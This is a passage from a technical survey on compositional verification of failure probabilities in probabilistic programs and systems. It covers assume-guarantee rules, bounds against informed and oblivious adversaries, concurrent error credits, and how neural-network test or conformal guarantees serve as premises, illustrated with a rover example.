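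The sensor satisfies A with probability 0.8. A device that receives a warning in at least 80% of runs fails in at most 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 of all runs. The rule therefore gives a lower bound of 0.98 on the probability of G, which here equals the exact probability.

To see why the rule is sound, take any strategy for the combined system. It also determines how the sensor behaves on its own, so by the first premise A holds with probability at least 0.8. Both components take part in "warn" and "shutdown", so A has the same probability for the device. The second premise then applies to the device and gives G.

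### Why the second premise has two objectives

The device's model does not determine whether "warn" or "shutdown" arrives first, so both arrivals are possible actions in its starting state. Ordinary model checking would find the worst strategy, which is never to send a warning, and report a failure probability of 0.1. But this strategy violates the assumption, so the result does not apply to a device connected to the real sensor.

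The tool instead has to look for a strategy that does two things at once:

- It leaves out the warning with probability at most 0.2.
- It makes the device fail with probability above 0.02.

If no such strategy exists, the premise is true. The tool must check the two conditions together, because always warning meets the first and never warning meets the second. Problems of this kind are called multi-objective.

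The search must also include strategies that choose at random. The worst permitted strategy sends "warn" first with probability 0.8 and goes straight to "shutdown" with probability 0.2, which makes the device fail with probability exactly 0.02. Without random strategies, only the strategy that always warns first would satisfy the assumption, and the tool would wrongly report that the device never fails. The random choice represents the sensor's random fault, which the device's model does not contain.

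Linear programming optimizes over all these strategies at once. Let y be the probability that "shutdown" comes without a warning. Maximizing 0.1y subject to 0 ≤ y ≤ 0.2 gives 0.02. In a larger model, the unknowns are the average numbers of times a run takes each transition, and each state has an equation that balances arrivals and departures. The method takes time polynomial in the size of M₂ and of the automata for A and G.

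The same calculation shows how reliable the sensor has to be. If the sensor leaves out the warning with probability y, the system fails with probability at most 0.1y. The system therefore meets a target of 0.03 if the sensor leaves out the warning in at most 30% of runs.

### When a later component survives an earlier failure

For the sensor and the device, the plain sum is 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3. aHL can give a smaller total in two ways. If the verifier assumes that the warning arrives, the sensor contributes 0.2 and the device 0. If the verifier assumes nothing about the warning, the sensor contributes 0 and the device 0.1. The smaller total, 0.1, is still five times the true value.

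The difference comes from how each method treats a run in which A fails. aHL's sequence rule counts every such run as a failure of the whole system, but the device survives 90% of them. In general, let β₁ be the probability that the assumption fails. Let β₂ be the second component's failure bound when the assumption holds, and γ its failure bound when the assumption does not hold, where γ is at least β₂. If the assumption is settled before the second component acts, the total is at most

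β₂ + β₁ × (γ − β₂).

When γ = 1, this is Xie's bound for sequences, β₁ + β₂ − β₁β₂. The values from the example, β₁ = 0.2, β₂ = 0 and γ = 0.1, give 0.02. A smaller total therefore requires a second guarantee from the supplier about what the component does when its precondition is false. Most guarantees don't cover this case, so the verifier usually has to use γ = 1.

On the rover, a bumper switch could play the part of the device. Suppose it prevents harm in at least 90% of the cases where the camera misses an obstacle, whatever the circumstances of the miss. The bound on a harmful collision over the whole route falls from 0.022 to

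100 × 0.2 × (0.001 × 0.1 + 0.0001) = 0.004,

which is below the operator's target of 0.01, with the same camera and brakes. The 90% must hold for every kind of missed obstacle. If the camera mostly misses thin poles and the bumper doesn't notice them either, an average taken over all obstacles would justify nothing.

### Chains, circles and independent parts

A verifier can apply the rule repeatedly along a chain of components, using each component's guarantee as the assumption for the next. Kwiatkowska and colleagues also give a "circular" rule for pairs of components that rely on each other. The rule avoids circular reasoning by starting from a property that M₂ satisfies without any assumption. That property is the assumption for M₁'s guarantee, which is then the assumption for M₂'s final guarantee.

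The 2013 version covers more kinds of property, such as "the component eventually sends a request" and "the average time to do so is at most 5 seconds". The rules for these properties need a fairness condition, which requires every component to keep taking steps. Otherwise a strategy could violate an "eventually" property by never letting a component move.

Another rule is for components that share no actions. If one violates its guarantee with probability at most β₁ and the other with probability at most β₂, both do so with probability at most β₁ × β₂. This is valid when neither guarantee depends on an assumption. As printed, the rule also permits assumptions, and then it can give a false bound. Suppose each of two components can take a risky action that makes it fail, and each is assumed to do so in at most half of all runs. Each then fails with probability at most 0.5, and the rule gives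 a bound of 0.25 for both failing. But a strategy can toss one coin and make both components take the risky action whenever it lands heads. Both assumptions hold, and both components fail together with probability 0.5. The components' separate models cannot include this shared cause. In the consensus experiments, Kwiatkowska and colleagues use the rule to combine the probabilities that the coins of separate rounds fail, which requires no assumptions about the coins.

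### What the experiments found

Kwiatkowska and colleagues compared the rules with ordinary model checking in PRISM on the consensus algorithm and on Zeroconf. Zeroconf is a protocol in which a device joining a network picks a random address and sends several probes to check whether another device already uses it. In the table, failure means that the processes have not agreed by the last round, or that the device takes an address already in use or misses a deadline.

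| Model | States | Time, whole system | Time, by component | Failure probability, whole system | Failure bound, by component |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus, 2 processes, 3 rounds | 5,158 | 0.6 s | 0.9 s | 0.108 | 0.108 |
| Consensus, 3 processes, 3 rounds | 1,418,545 | 3,589 s | 23.5 s | 0.229 | 0.229 |
| Consensus, 3 processes, 4 rounds | 150,487,585 | 20,372 s | 200 s | 0.0525 | 0.0525 |
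| The same with a more reliable coin | 2,028,200,209 | out of memory | 243 s | none | 0.000623 |
| Zeroconf, 8 probes, address in use | 1,892,952 | 142 s | 32 s | 0.00000000095 | 0.000009 |
| Zeroconf, 4 probes, missed deadline | 2,288,771 | 50 s | 74 s | 0.00007 | 0.00031 |

Checking by component was roughly 100 or more times faster on the larger consensus models, and the results agreed wherever PRISM could finish both calculations. It also produced a bound for a model too large to check as a whole. The extra work was not worthwhile on the smallest model.

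For Zeroconf with eight probes, however, the bound is more than 9,000 times the true probability. If the target were one in a million, the system would meet it comfortably, but the compositional proof would fail. The assumptions probably left out details of the components' behaviour that matter for such rare failures. For some properties, using the rules was also slower than checking the whole system. Proving that Zeroconf terminates with probability 1 took 15 seconds by component and 1.4 seconds for the whole system. In 2010, Kwiatkowska and colleagues attributed the slower cases to solving large linear programs, which takes longer than the highly optimized methods PRISM uses for ordinary queries.

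### Finding assumptions by hand, learning or refinement

In these experiments, people wrote the assumptions by hand, using what they knew about the models. A useful assumption must be much simpler than the component it describes but still contain enough to prove the goal. Feng, Kwiatkowska and Parker (2010), in *Compositional Verification of Probabilistic Systems using Learning*, automated the writing of assumptions.

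Their method first separates the property A from its probability. Lowering p_A makes the first premise easier to satisfy and the second harder. For any candidate A, the tool can therefore compute the highest p_A that M₁ achieves and test the second premise with that value. The remaining task is to find A, which is an ordinary automaton without probabilities.

To find it, the tool uses L*, an algorithm that learns an automaton by asking questions about it. Feng, Kwiatkowska and Parker, in *Automated Learning of Probabilistic Assumptions for Compositional Reasoning*, describe the procedure:

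- L* proposes a sequence of actions. The tool checks whether M₂ would still achieve the goal if M₁ produced only that sequence. If so, the sequence belongs in the assumption.
- After enough answers, L* proposes an automaton, and the tool tests it as the assumption.
- If the test neither proves nor refutes the goal, the tool looks for sequences that explain why and returns them to L*, which proposes a better automaton.

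For the sensor and the device, the first proposal fails and the second is "warn before shutdown".

The procedure can fail because several sequences may each be harmless alone but violate the goal in combination. The rule is also incomplete, so a true goal may have no assumption of this form that proves it. Every attempt, even an unfinished one, still gives a lower and an upper bound on the system's probability of success.

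Feng and colleagues tried the method on software from NASA's Mars Exploration Rovers. An arbiter decides which program may use shared equipment such as the motors and the antennas. Communication has priority over driving, so the arbiter may have to send a message withdrawing permission to drive. In the model, this message occasionally gets lost. The goal is that, for a given number of cycles, the rover never has permission to drive and to communicate at the same time.

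| Model | Time, by component with learning | Time, whole system |
|---|---|---|
| Arbiter, 3 programs, 5 resources | 29.8 s | 48.2 s |
| Arbiter, 4 programs, 5 resources | 122.9 s | out of memory |
| Arbiter, 5 programs, 5 resources | 3,903 s | out of memory |
| Client and server model, size 7 | 484.6 s | 0.08 s |

The learned assumptions in the arbiter models had only four states, while some of the components had millions. To get these results, the tool had to treat each program as a separate component. It ran out of memory when it split the same three arbiter models into two parts. The real arbiter serves 11 programs and 15 resources, more than any of the models. The whole client and server model was small enough to check almost instantly, and learning took about 6,000 times as long.

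Komuravelli, Păsăreanu and Clarke (2012), in *Assume-Guarantee Abstraction Refinement for Probabilistic Systems*, use a different kind of assumption, a model with probabilistic transitions. The assumption must be able to match every step of the component it replaces, with the same probabilities, a relation called strong simulation. The tool starts with a coarse version of the component as the assumption and checks whether this version and the rest of the system together meet the specification. If they don't, the tool examines the counterexample, which is a tree of possible runs. If the counterexample arises only because the assumption is too coarse, the tool refines the assumption and checks again.

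The search always ends because the number of rounds is at most the number of states in the component. The rule is also complete, because in the worst case the component can serve as its own assumption, although verification then saves nothing. Strong simulation is a strict requirement that can make assumptions large, but Komuravelli and colleagues obtained small assumptions in their examples and saved both time and memory.

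### Unknown parameters and ranges of probability

All these rules need an exact probability for every transition. In *Compositional Reasoning for Parametric Probabilistic Automata*, Mertens, Quatmann and Katoen (2025) allow transition probabilities to be polynomials in unknown parameters. A parameter might be the level of radio interference, which affects several components at once. If the premises hold for every parameter value in a chosen region, so does the conclusion.

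Their example has a sender, a broadcast channel and a receiver. For all parameter values in the region, the verifier proves three statements:

- The sender suffers a collision with probability below 0.1.
- If so, the channel broadcasts the message with probability at least 0.8.
- If so, the receiver gets it with probability at least 0.7.

The whole system then delivers the message with probability at least 0.7 throughout the region. No step requires a model of all three components together.

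If the verifier can use their monotonicity rule to show that raising a parameter never lowers the system's failure probability, it only has to check the parameter's highest value. For the rover, the weighted bound is 0.11q when each junction has an obstacle with probability q. This bound rises with q, so its value of 0.022 at q = 0.2 also covers every route with fewer obstacles.

With fixed numbers, a tool can compute the worst failure probability in polynomial time. But deciding whether a bound holds for all parameter values is as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial inequalities has no real solution, a problem with no known polynomial-time algorithm. Keeping each check small therefore helps more with parameters than with fixed numbers.

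If the verifier knows only a range for each probability, such as 0.0005 to 0.001, a different model applies, in which an imaginary opponent called "nature" picks any probabilities within the permitted ranges at every step. Mertens, Quatmann and Katoen (2026), in *Compositional Reasoning for Probabilistic Automata with Uncertainty*, prove assume-guarantee rules for this model. The rules require that the set of permitted distributions is convex, meaning that any mixture of two permitted distributions is also permitted, and that nature can vary its choice with the history of the run.

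Both conditions concern how a component behaves when modelled alone. In the combined system, nature may pick one value for the camera when the brakes are warm and another when they are cold. A model of the camera alone does not include brake temperature, so it sees only a mixture of the two values, in proportions that can change during the run. The camera's model must permit such mixtures and changes, or its guarantee may not cover what happens in the full system. If the ranges do not meet the conditions, a verifier can enlarge the ranges until they do. The result is still a valid upper bound, but may be looser. Ranges estimated from data hold only at some confidence level, which the total must take into account.

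Mertens and colleagues also warn against a common shortcut for combining components, multiplying the endpoints of their probability ranges. Suppose each of two components fails with probability between 0.1 and 0.2. The shortcut gives a range of 0.01 to 0.04 for both failing and 0.08 to 0.18 for only the first failing. These ranges allow 0.04 and 0.18 together, which would make the first component fail with probability 0.22, above its limit of 0.2. A guarantee proved for the component alone would no longer hold in the combined model.

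Parameters can also capture dependence between probabilities that separate ranges lose. Suppose a camera raises a false alarm with probability 0.001 × (1 − p) and misses an obstacle with probability 0.001 × p, where p increases with the detection threshold. If p is a parameter, the two probabilities always add up to 0.001. If each probability instead has its own range of 0 to 0.001, both can reach their maximum at once, and the sum can be as high as 0.002.

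## Bounds that hold against adversaries and schedulers

Between a program's steps, a user may choose the next query, an attacker may pick an input, or an operating system's scheduler may decide which part of a concurrent program runs next. Nobody can assign probabilities to these choices, so a failure bound has to hold for all of them. Here, "opponent" means whatever makes these choices, hostile or not. The bound depends on what the opponent knows when choosing.

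A coin game shows how much this matters:

```
coin   := heads or tails, with probability 1/2 each
call   := a side that the opponent names
failed := (call = coin)
```

An informed opponent, who can see the coin, names the side it shows, and the system fails with probability 1. An oblivious opponent can't see the coin. If it names heads with probability q, the system fails with probability q/2 + (1 − q)/2 = 1/2, whatever q is. The two bounds combine a maximum and an average in different orders:

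- Informed: for each side of the coin, take the worst call, then average over the coin. The result is 1.
- Oblivious: for each call, average over the coin, then take the worst call. The result is 1/2.

The worst-case failure probability against an informed opponent is never smaller than against an oblivious one, so a bound proved against the first also holds against the second. A model checker normally computes the probability for an informed opponent, because strategies in a Markov decision process can depend on the whole history. If the opponent has to name a side of a fair coin before the toss, neither kind of opponent has seen the outcome, and both probabilities are 1/2.

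### Calls to unknown code in aHL

Barthe and colleagues distinguish internal procedures, whose code the verifier has, from external ones, which an opponent controls. An external procedure runs in its own memory and receives only what the program passes to it. The verifier knows only the return value's type, such as "a side of a coin". Any condition the proof needs after the call must therefore hold for every value of that type.

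For the coin game, aHL's rules give only the bound 1. After the toss, the proof would have to show that `call` differs from `coin` for both possible calls, and no condition on the coin ensures that. The true probability is 1/2 because the external procedure can't read the coin, but aHL's conditions describe single states and cannot express that the coin is still secret. If the program gets the call before the toss, the verifier can use the sampling rule to exclude the named side, which adds 1/2 to the bound.

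The bounds in aHL do not depend on secrecy, so they hold even when an adversary chooses inputs adaptively, based on earlier outputs. In the interactive version of Sparse Vector, an external procedure receives the answer to each query before choosing the next. The total failure bound for n queries is still β, because the guarantee for each answer holds whatever the query is and for any noisy threshold close to the true one. The answers may reveal something about the noisy threshold, but even an adversary who knew it exactly could not raise the failure probability above β.

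The noise on the threshold stays within (2/ε) ln((n + 1)/β), and the noise on each query within twice that. Every answer is therefore correct up to an error of

(6/ε) ln((n + 1)/β),

or about 59 for 1,000 queries with ε = 1 and β = 0.05. An opponent who had to submit all the queries in advance would face the same bound. In Online Multiplicative Weights, the opponent even receives the artificial copy of the database before choosing each question. It can aim at the copy's errors, but the number of corrections still cannot exceed c.

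### Limits on the opponent's calls and memory

Sparse Vector's main program calls the opponent and decides how many queries to accept. In a network service, the attacker makes the calls and could continue until one fails. If each call fails with probability 0.001, at least one of 10,000 independent calls almost certainly fails.

*Higher-order probabilistic adversarial computations* models an attacker as a program that takes the system's procedures as inputs. The attacker's type limits it to at most k calls to these procedures and lets it read and write only its own region of memory, so it can affect the procedures' private data only by calling them. Between calls it may compute anything. If each call breaks an invariant with probability at most δ, the whole attack breaks it with probability at most kδ.

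The paper's second logic, which bounds averages, handles an attack on a Bloom filter. The attacker inserts up to k items, choosing each one after seeing the results so far, and tries to set as many bits as possible. With m bits and ℓ hash functions, the average number of set bits is at most

m × (1 − ((m − 1)/m)^(ℓk)).

For 10,000 bits, seven hash functions and 1,000 insertions, this is about 5,034 bits. A user who inserts 1,000 different items without planning sets the same number on average. Planning doesn't help because the model draws an item's hash values only when the attacker first inserts it, so the attacker can't know them when choosing the item.

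Real hash functions are often public, so an attacker could compute hash values privately and insert only items that each set seven new bits, for a total approaching 7,000. The bound does not apply to this attacker because the private evaluations are not among the counted calls.

### Concurrent programs in Coneris

A concurrent program runs several threads that share memory, and a scheduler decides which thread takes the next step. In *Modular Reasoning about Error Bounds for Concurrent Probabilistic Programs*, Li, Aguirre and colleagues (2025) extend error credits to such programs in a logic called Coneris. Its bounds hold for every scheduler, including one that can read the whole memory and the state of every thread, and can make its own random choices.

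In the paper's first example, two threads each draw a number from 0 to 3 and add it to a shared counter that starts at 0. The program fails if the counter is still 0 at the end, which happens with probability 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16. If one thread made both draws, 1/16 of a credit would be enough to prove this bound. The verifier would turn that 1/16 into 1/4 if the first draw is 0, and then into a full credit if the second is also 0.

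The usual rule for parallel programs requires the verifier to divide the credits between the two threads before they start. When a thread draws 0, its credits can at most quadruple. If each thread starts with 1/32, they end with at most 1/8 each, or 1/4 together, but the proof needs 1. Dividing the credits works only with a starting total of 1/4, which is four times the true failure probability.

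Coneris avoids the division by keeping the credits in a shared invariant, a condition that any thread may use during a single indivisible step if it restores the condition afterwards. In this program, the invariant contains the following credits:

| Draws so far | Shared credits |
|---|---|
| none | 1/16 |
| one thread has drawn 0 | 1/4 |
| both threads have drawn 0 | 1, so this case needs no further proof |
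| at least one thread has drawn another number | 0 |

Whichever thread draws first uses the 1/16, so the order doesn't matter.

A library procedure is harder to handle because it may take many steps, and other threads can run between them. It might produce its number from 0 to 3 with two coin tosses, or by drawing from 0 to 4 and trying again after a 4. Coneris lets the verifier draw the value in advance, inside the proof, and store it on a "tape" that the procedure reads later. The verifier redistributes the shared credits when making this early draw. The tapes don't change how the program behaves, so the bound also holds without them. Li and colleagues show that the coin-toss version, the retry version and a direct draw all satisfy the same specification, which presents the procedure to the client as a single random draw.

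Their largest example in the main paper is a Bloom filter in which N threads insert N different items at the same time. Let E(l, b) be the probability of a false "present" when b of the S bits are set and l hash values are still to come. With k hash functions,

E(0, b) = (b/S)ᵏ,

E(l + 1, b) = (b/S) × E(l, b) + (1 − b/S) × E(l, b + 1).

The second line is an average over whether the next hash value hits a bit that is already set, so it gives the exact way to distribute the credits. The proof draws all the hash values before the insertions begin. These values determine which bits the threads will set, and the scheduler can change only the order in which the bits are set. The bound is E(kN, 0), the same as for one thread. For 10,000 bits, 1,000 items and seven hash functions, it is about 0.0082, compared with 0.012 from the Chernoff bound in LINA.

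Drawing early can also make a bound worse. In another of their programs, threads 0 and 1 both request a shared random bit, which the program draws at the first request. The program fails if the bit differs from the number of the thread that asked first. As in the version of the coin game where the scheduler chooses before the toss, the failure probability is 1/2. If the proof drew the bit before either thread ran, it would have to allow for the scheduler picking the wrong thread, and the bound would be 1. Drawing a separate bit for each thread in advance and requiring each bit to match its thread's number gives 3/4. To get 1/2, the verifier has to draw the bit during the first request.

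### Opponents who choose in advance

Coneris cannot yet exploit limits on a scheduler's information. *Oblivious Probabilistic Outcome Logic* (OPOL) can, when the opponent fixes all its choices before the run. The opponent knows the program and writes an infinite list of choices, and the program takes the next entry each time it needs one. In the coin game, the call is the first entry, so it is independent of the coin and OPOL can prove the bound of 1/2.

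The paper's main example is a cache that holds one of two memory pages. In each round the opponent requests a page. If the page isn't in the cache, the program counts a miss and tosses a coin to decide which page to keep. An informed opponent always requests the missing page, so all n requests miss. An oblivious one makes all n miss with probability 1/2ⁿ, about one in a million for 20 requests. But an oblivious opponent that alternates between the two pages still makes about two thirds of its requests miss in the long run, because a page stays in the cache after a hit.

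An opponent who never sees the coin may still be able to match it. Suppose a program tosses a coin with sides 0 and 1, asks the opponent for an extra choice only if the coin shows 0, and then asks the opponent to call the coin. The opponent answers from a list that starts with 1, 0. If the coin shows 1, the call is the first entry, 1. If it shows 0, the extra choice uses up the first entry and the call is the second, 0. The call matches the coin every time, so the failure probability is 1.

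OPOL therefore marks each random value as private or leaked. A value is private if the number of list entries used so far has the same distribution whatever the value is. The frame rule can preserve a value's independence across an opponent's choice only if the value is private. If this program asked for an extra choice whichever way the coin landed, the coin would be private again and the bound would return to 1/2.

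### Opponents who adapt without seeing the secret

Many attackers fit neither description, because they react to what the system sends them but cannot read its secrets. Elton, Li and colleagues' logic for unknown code, covers these attackers. Its proofs represent an undecided secret as an "urn", the set of equally likely values the secret could still have. In the coin game, the urn contains heads and tails. Once the opponent names a side, the verifier settles the urn and spends half a credit to exclude that side.

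Li and colleagues give the opponent two procedures, one that tosses the coin again and one that turns it over, and let it call them any number of times. The coin still ends on each side with probability 1/2, apart from runs that never end. A third procedure that returned the coin's value would let the opponent choose which side it ended on. The proof would then fail, because returning the value forces the verifier to settle the urn too soon.

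An urn can also shrink gradually. Suppose an attacker has three attempts at a PIN with 10,000 possible values. The verifier starts with 3/10,000 credits. The first guess is correct with probability 1/10,000, and a correct guess takes a full credit. If the guess is wrong, the urn has 9,999 values left and the verifier has 2/9,999 credits, enough for two more guesses. The attacker's chance of success is therefore at most 0.0003, even though the attacker learns from every wrong guess.

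In a larger example, the coin decides whether two messages come from the same device or from two devices picked independently, and the attacker has to say which. Each device sends a fresh random number together with a hash of that number and its own key. The attacker may compute up to M hashes. With R possible random numbers and K possible keys, the attacker is right with probability at most

1/2 + 1/R + 2M/K.

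The 1/2 covers a blind guess, 1/R covers the two random numbers being equal, and 2M/K covers the attacker trying the key behind either message. With a million keys, 1,000 hashes and a very large R, the bound is about 0.502. If the attacker could see the coin, it would always guess correctly.

Elton's urns cover only uniform choices from finite sets, and its programs are single-threaded. Neither Elton nor OPOL covers an attacker who adapts to a concurrent system's outputs without seeing its secrets.

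### Choosing the opponent

The safe default is to assume an informed opponent, and this often doesn't raise the bound. In Sparse Vector and the two-thread counter, knowing the earlier random values doesn't help the opponent make the system fail. Where it would help, the designer may be able to delay the random draw until after the opponent chooses, as in the coin game where the opponent calls before the toss. Otherwise, the smaller bound holds only if the random values stay secret, so the verifier has to check everything the opponent can observe, including response times and the number of requests. If the result of the toss leaks with probability 0.01, regardless of which side the coin shows, the bound rises from 0.5 to 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.5 = 0.505.

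The rover's total of 0.022 depends on an assumption of this kind, that the probability of an obstacle is 0.2. An adversary who wants a collision can put an obstacle at every junction. The bound then rises to the plain sum, 0.11, as long as the camera's 0.001 holds for any obstacle the adversary might choose.

An average guarantee gives less protection than a worst-case one. A camera might miss 5% of obstacles in fog but only 0.1% overall. The 0.1% figure holds only if obstacles appear independently of the weather. Someone who waits for fog before putting an obstacle in the road raises the probability of a miss from 0.1% to 5%.

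## Using a neural network's guarantee as a premise

The rover's total of 0.022 depends on the camera network missing an obstacle with probability at most 0.001. That bound is a premise in the logics described so far, whatever the evidence for it. For a neural network, the evidence usually takes one of four forms.

| Evidence | Premise | Averages over | Needed for a state-wise bound |
|---|---|---|---|
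| Proof for every input in a region | β = 0, with the region as precondition | nothing | nothing more |
| Probability computed for a stated input distribution | β for a step that draws an input and runs the network | inputs | a fresh draw from that distribution at every use |
| Failure rate estimated from tests | the same, at a confidence level | inputs | the same, or tests in separate cells and a limit on variation within each cell |
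| Conformal prediction with error rate α | β = α for one new input | inputs and calibration data | the same as for tests, and a stricter threshold |

### Proofs for every input in a region

Some solvers can prove that a network's output satisfies a condition for every input in a region. For a steering network, the condition might be that the command steers the vehicle back towards the lane centre whenever it is up to 1 metre off. In a triple, the region is the precondition, the condition is the postcondition, and β is 0. If the rest of the system might let the input leave the region, the probability of that is added to the total failure bound.

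*Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (2026) describes how to use such a proof in a larger one. The verifier looks for a property ψ such that any function with ψ would make the whole system safe. A specialised solver proves that the network has ψ, and a theorem prover verifies the rest of the system. After retraining, the network needs a new proof of ψ, but the proof for the rest of the system remains valid.

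Both tools must interpret ψ the same way, although the network works with scaled numbers and the system's requirements concern metres and degrees. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) calls this mismatch the "embedding gap". *Vehicle* (2024) bridges it by translating specifications written in a single language for both tools, and demonstrates the method on a small neural car controller.

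Camera images are harder because no formula describes all the images that show an obstacle 10 metres away, so a solver cannot check them all. It can check small changes to stored images, but a new image is covered only if it nearly matches a stored one. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) replaces the camera with a learned model that produces observations from the vehicle's state and some extra inputs, then computes bounds that hold for all permitted values of those inputs. This gives β = 0 for the learned model, but the verifier still has to account for how the real camera differs from that model.

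Developers have also applied contracts to language models. *ToolGate* (2026) attaches Hoare-style preconditions and postconditions to a model's calls to external tools. *A DbC Inspired Neurosymbolic Layer for Trustworthy Agent Design* (2025) adds a contract layer to software agents and cites the union-bound logic as related work. But a search of the literature up to December 2026 found no program logic that covers both neural components and failure probabilities. A verifier can still treat the network as an external procedure in aHL and assume a triple about it. The logic then guarantees that the failure probabilities are added correctly, but a person has to check that the assumed triple matches the evidence.

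### Probabilities for a stated distribution of inputs

Suppose an analyst computes that a network fails with probability β on inputs drawn from a distribution D. This is an average guarantee, so it cannot serve as a premise about the statement y := N(x), which must hold for every x. It does support a premise about a longer piece of program:

x := a fresh draw from D; y := N(x).

That piece fails with probability β from every starting state, because the draw doesn't depend on the state. The repair works only if the real system gets its inputs the same way.

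If the real distribution differs from D but makes no input more than r times as likely, the failure probability is at most r × β. For example, if fog accounts for 1% of D, a rover that drives only in fog sees each foggy image up to 100 times as often. An average miss probability of 0.001 under D then guarantees only that the rover's miss probability in fog is at most 0.1.

The randomness can also come from the network itself. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word) and then draws one. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models* (2026) builds a Markov chain from these probabilities and runs a model checker on it. For a fixed prompt, the result is a state-wise bound, where the state includes the prompt. Combining results over a population of prompts again gives an average.

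### What tests can support

Most failure rates for networks come from tests. If the true failure probability is above β, then n independent tests all succeed with probability below (1 − β)ⁿ. To support a bound of 0.001 at 95% confidence without seeing a failure, a tester needs

0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05, or n ≥ 2,995.

The number of tests needed is roughly 3/β if none fail. If one test fails, the tester needs about 4,740 tests in total for the same bound. The tester must also choose the number of tests in advance. A network with a true failure probability of 0.001 has a 5% chance of passing all 2,995 tests, but a 23% chance of doing so at least once in five fresh attempts.

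For the rover, the test images have to contain an obstacle. Four in five ordinary junctions are clear, so collecting 2,995 such images would take about 15,000 junctions. The result is still an average over obstacles.

To get closer to a state-wise bound, the tester can divide the inputs into K cells, for example by distance, light and viewing angle, and test each cell separately. By the union bound, all the cells' bounds hold together with at least 95% confidence if each is false with probability at most 0.05/K. Each cell then needs about ln(K/0.05)/β tests.

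| Cells | Confidence per cell | Tests per cell without a failure | Total tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 2,995 | 2,995 |
| 10 | 99.5% | 5,296 | 52,960 |
| 100 | 99.95% | 7,598 | 759,800 |
| 1,000 | 99.995% | 9,899 | 9,899,000 |

The higher confidence multiplies the number of tests per cell by only 3.3, and nearly all of the increase in the total comes from repeating the tests in 1,000 cells. Using the independence of the cells' test data instead of the union bound would save only 25 tests per cell. The network's true failure probability must also be far below the bound for it to be likely to pass. If that probability is 0.0001, the network passes 9,899 tests in a row only 37% of the time, so most cells would need more tests.

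In return, the bound no longer depends on how often the rover visits each cell, but it is still an average within each cell. If one obstacle in a thousand is a thin pole that the network always misses, the cell can still meet the 0.001 bound, even though a rover on a road lined with such poles would miss them all.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns past errors into a safety margin for the next prediction. Suppose the rover's network estimates the distance to an obstacle. An engineer records how far it overestimates the distance in N calibration images and sorts these errors from smallest to largest. For a permitted error rate α, the margin is the error at position

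⌈(N + 1)(1 − α)⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up. With N = 999 and α = 0.001, this is position 999, the largest error in the calibration data. The rover then brakes as if every obstacle were closer by that margin.

The proof requires the new error to be exchangeable with the old ones, meaning that every order of the 1,000 errors is equally likely. The margin is too small only if the new error is the largest of the 1,000, which happens with probability at most 1/1,000. The proof requires no assumptions about the network or the shape of the error distribution.

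This guarantee needed only 999 images, compared with 2,995 tests, because it is weaker. Its probability is taken over the random draw of both the calibration data and the new image. Once the engineer has fixed the margin, the true failure probability may be above or below 0.001. The chance that it exceeds x is at most (1 − x)⁹⁹⁹, which is 37% for x = 0.001 and 5% for x = 0.003. To be 95% confident that the failure probability is at most 0.001, the engineer has to use the largest error from 2,995 images, which is also the number of failure-free tests required.

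Conformal coverage can serve as a premise in a union bound, but not in a rule that requires a guarantee at every state. If obstacle images at every junction are exchangeable with the calibration images, the camera contributes 100 × 0.2 × 0.001 = 0.02 to the bound, as before. This figure already averages over good and bad calibration sets.

Geng, Waite and colleagues note in *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (2025) that if each of T steps has its own bound, each bound must use error rate α/T to keep the total at α. For α = 0.05 and 100 steps, each step gets 0.0005, and a finite margin requires at least 1,999 calibration runs. An engineer can instead score each run by its largest error at any step. Each run is then a single data point, so the steps within it may depend on one another, and 19 runs are enough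 for a finite margin.

Proofs sometimes assume more than this method provides. *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (2026) combines conformal coverage with an estimate from randomly drawn starting states. Its theorem assumes that coverage holds for every fixed starting state, but calibration on a mixture of starting states gives coverage only on average over them.

Counting different kinds of failure separately can make the margin smaller. A car may infer a pedestrian's intent incorrectly, or its learned safety filter may permit a dangerous action even when the inference is correct. *Permissive Safety Through Trusted Inference* (2026) counts rare inference failures separately, so they don't inflate the margin for the filter. In a simulated encounter between a vehicle and a pedestrian, this method certified a substantially more permissive filter than standard conformal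 prediction did.

### Adding confidence to failure

Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, argue for treating confidence formally, because engineers can rarely be certain that a safety claim is true. For a tested component, let δ be 1 minus the confidence level. Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, place one probability inside another, which in this notation gives

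Pr over test data [ Pr over runs [failure] ≤ β ] ≥ 1 − δ.

A proof in aHL or the expectation calculus concerns the inner probability. Its conclusion is true if all its premises are, so the verifier can add up the δ values separately. If the rover's camera and brake bounds each have 95% confidence, both are true with at least 90% confidence. The verifier can then conclude with 90% confidence that the probability of a collision on the route is at most 0.022.

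The sum of the βs includes a component's β once for each time the rover uses the component, but the sum of the δs includes its δ only once, because all 100 junctions rely on the same test data.

The union bound can also merge the results into one number. The probability that the tests are misleading or the drive ends in a collision is at most

δ + β = 0.10 + 0.022 = 0.122.

This is correct but a poor guide to what will happen over many drives. If both component bounds are true, 1,000 drives will have at most 22 collisions on average. If one is false, it is false for every drive, and there could be far more collisions. An operator who sees only 0.122 cannot tell a rover that crashes on 12% of its drives from one that is probably much safer but has had little testing.

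Reporting the confidence and the failure bound separately also lets readers see which is easier to improve by testing. Raising the camera's confidence from 95% to 99.9% takes 6,905 tests without a failure instead of 2,995. Lowering its failure bound to 0.0001 at 95% confidence takes 29,956.

A network that passes a test at 95% confidence can have more than a 5% chance of being worse than its bound. Suppose a company tests 100 networks against a bound of one missed obstacle in 1,000. Ninety of them miss slightly more than that, and the other 10 miss one in 10,000. On average, about 4.5 of the worse networks and 7.4 of the better ones pass all 2,995 tests, so about 38% of the networks that pass are worse than the bound. Calculating the probability for a particular network requires some prior knowledge of how good the candidates are.

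### TaxiNet

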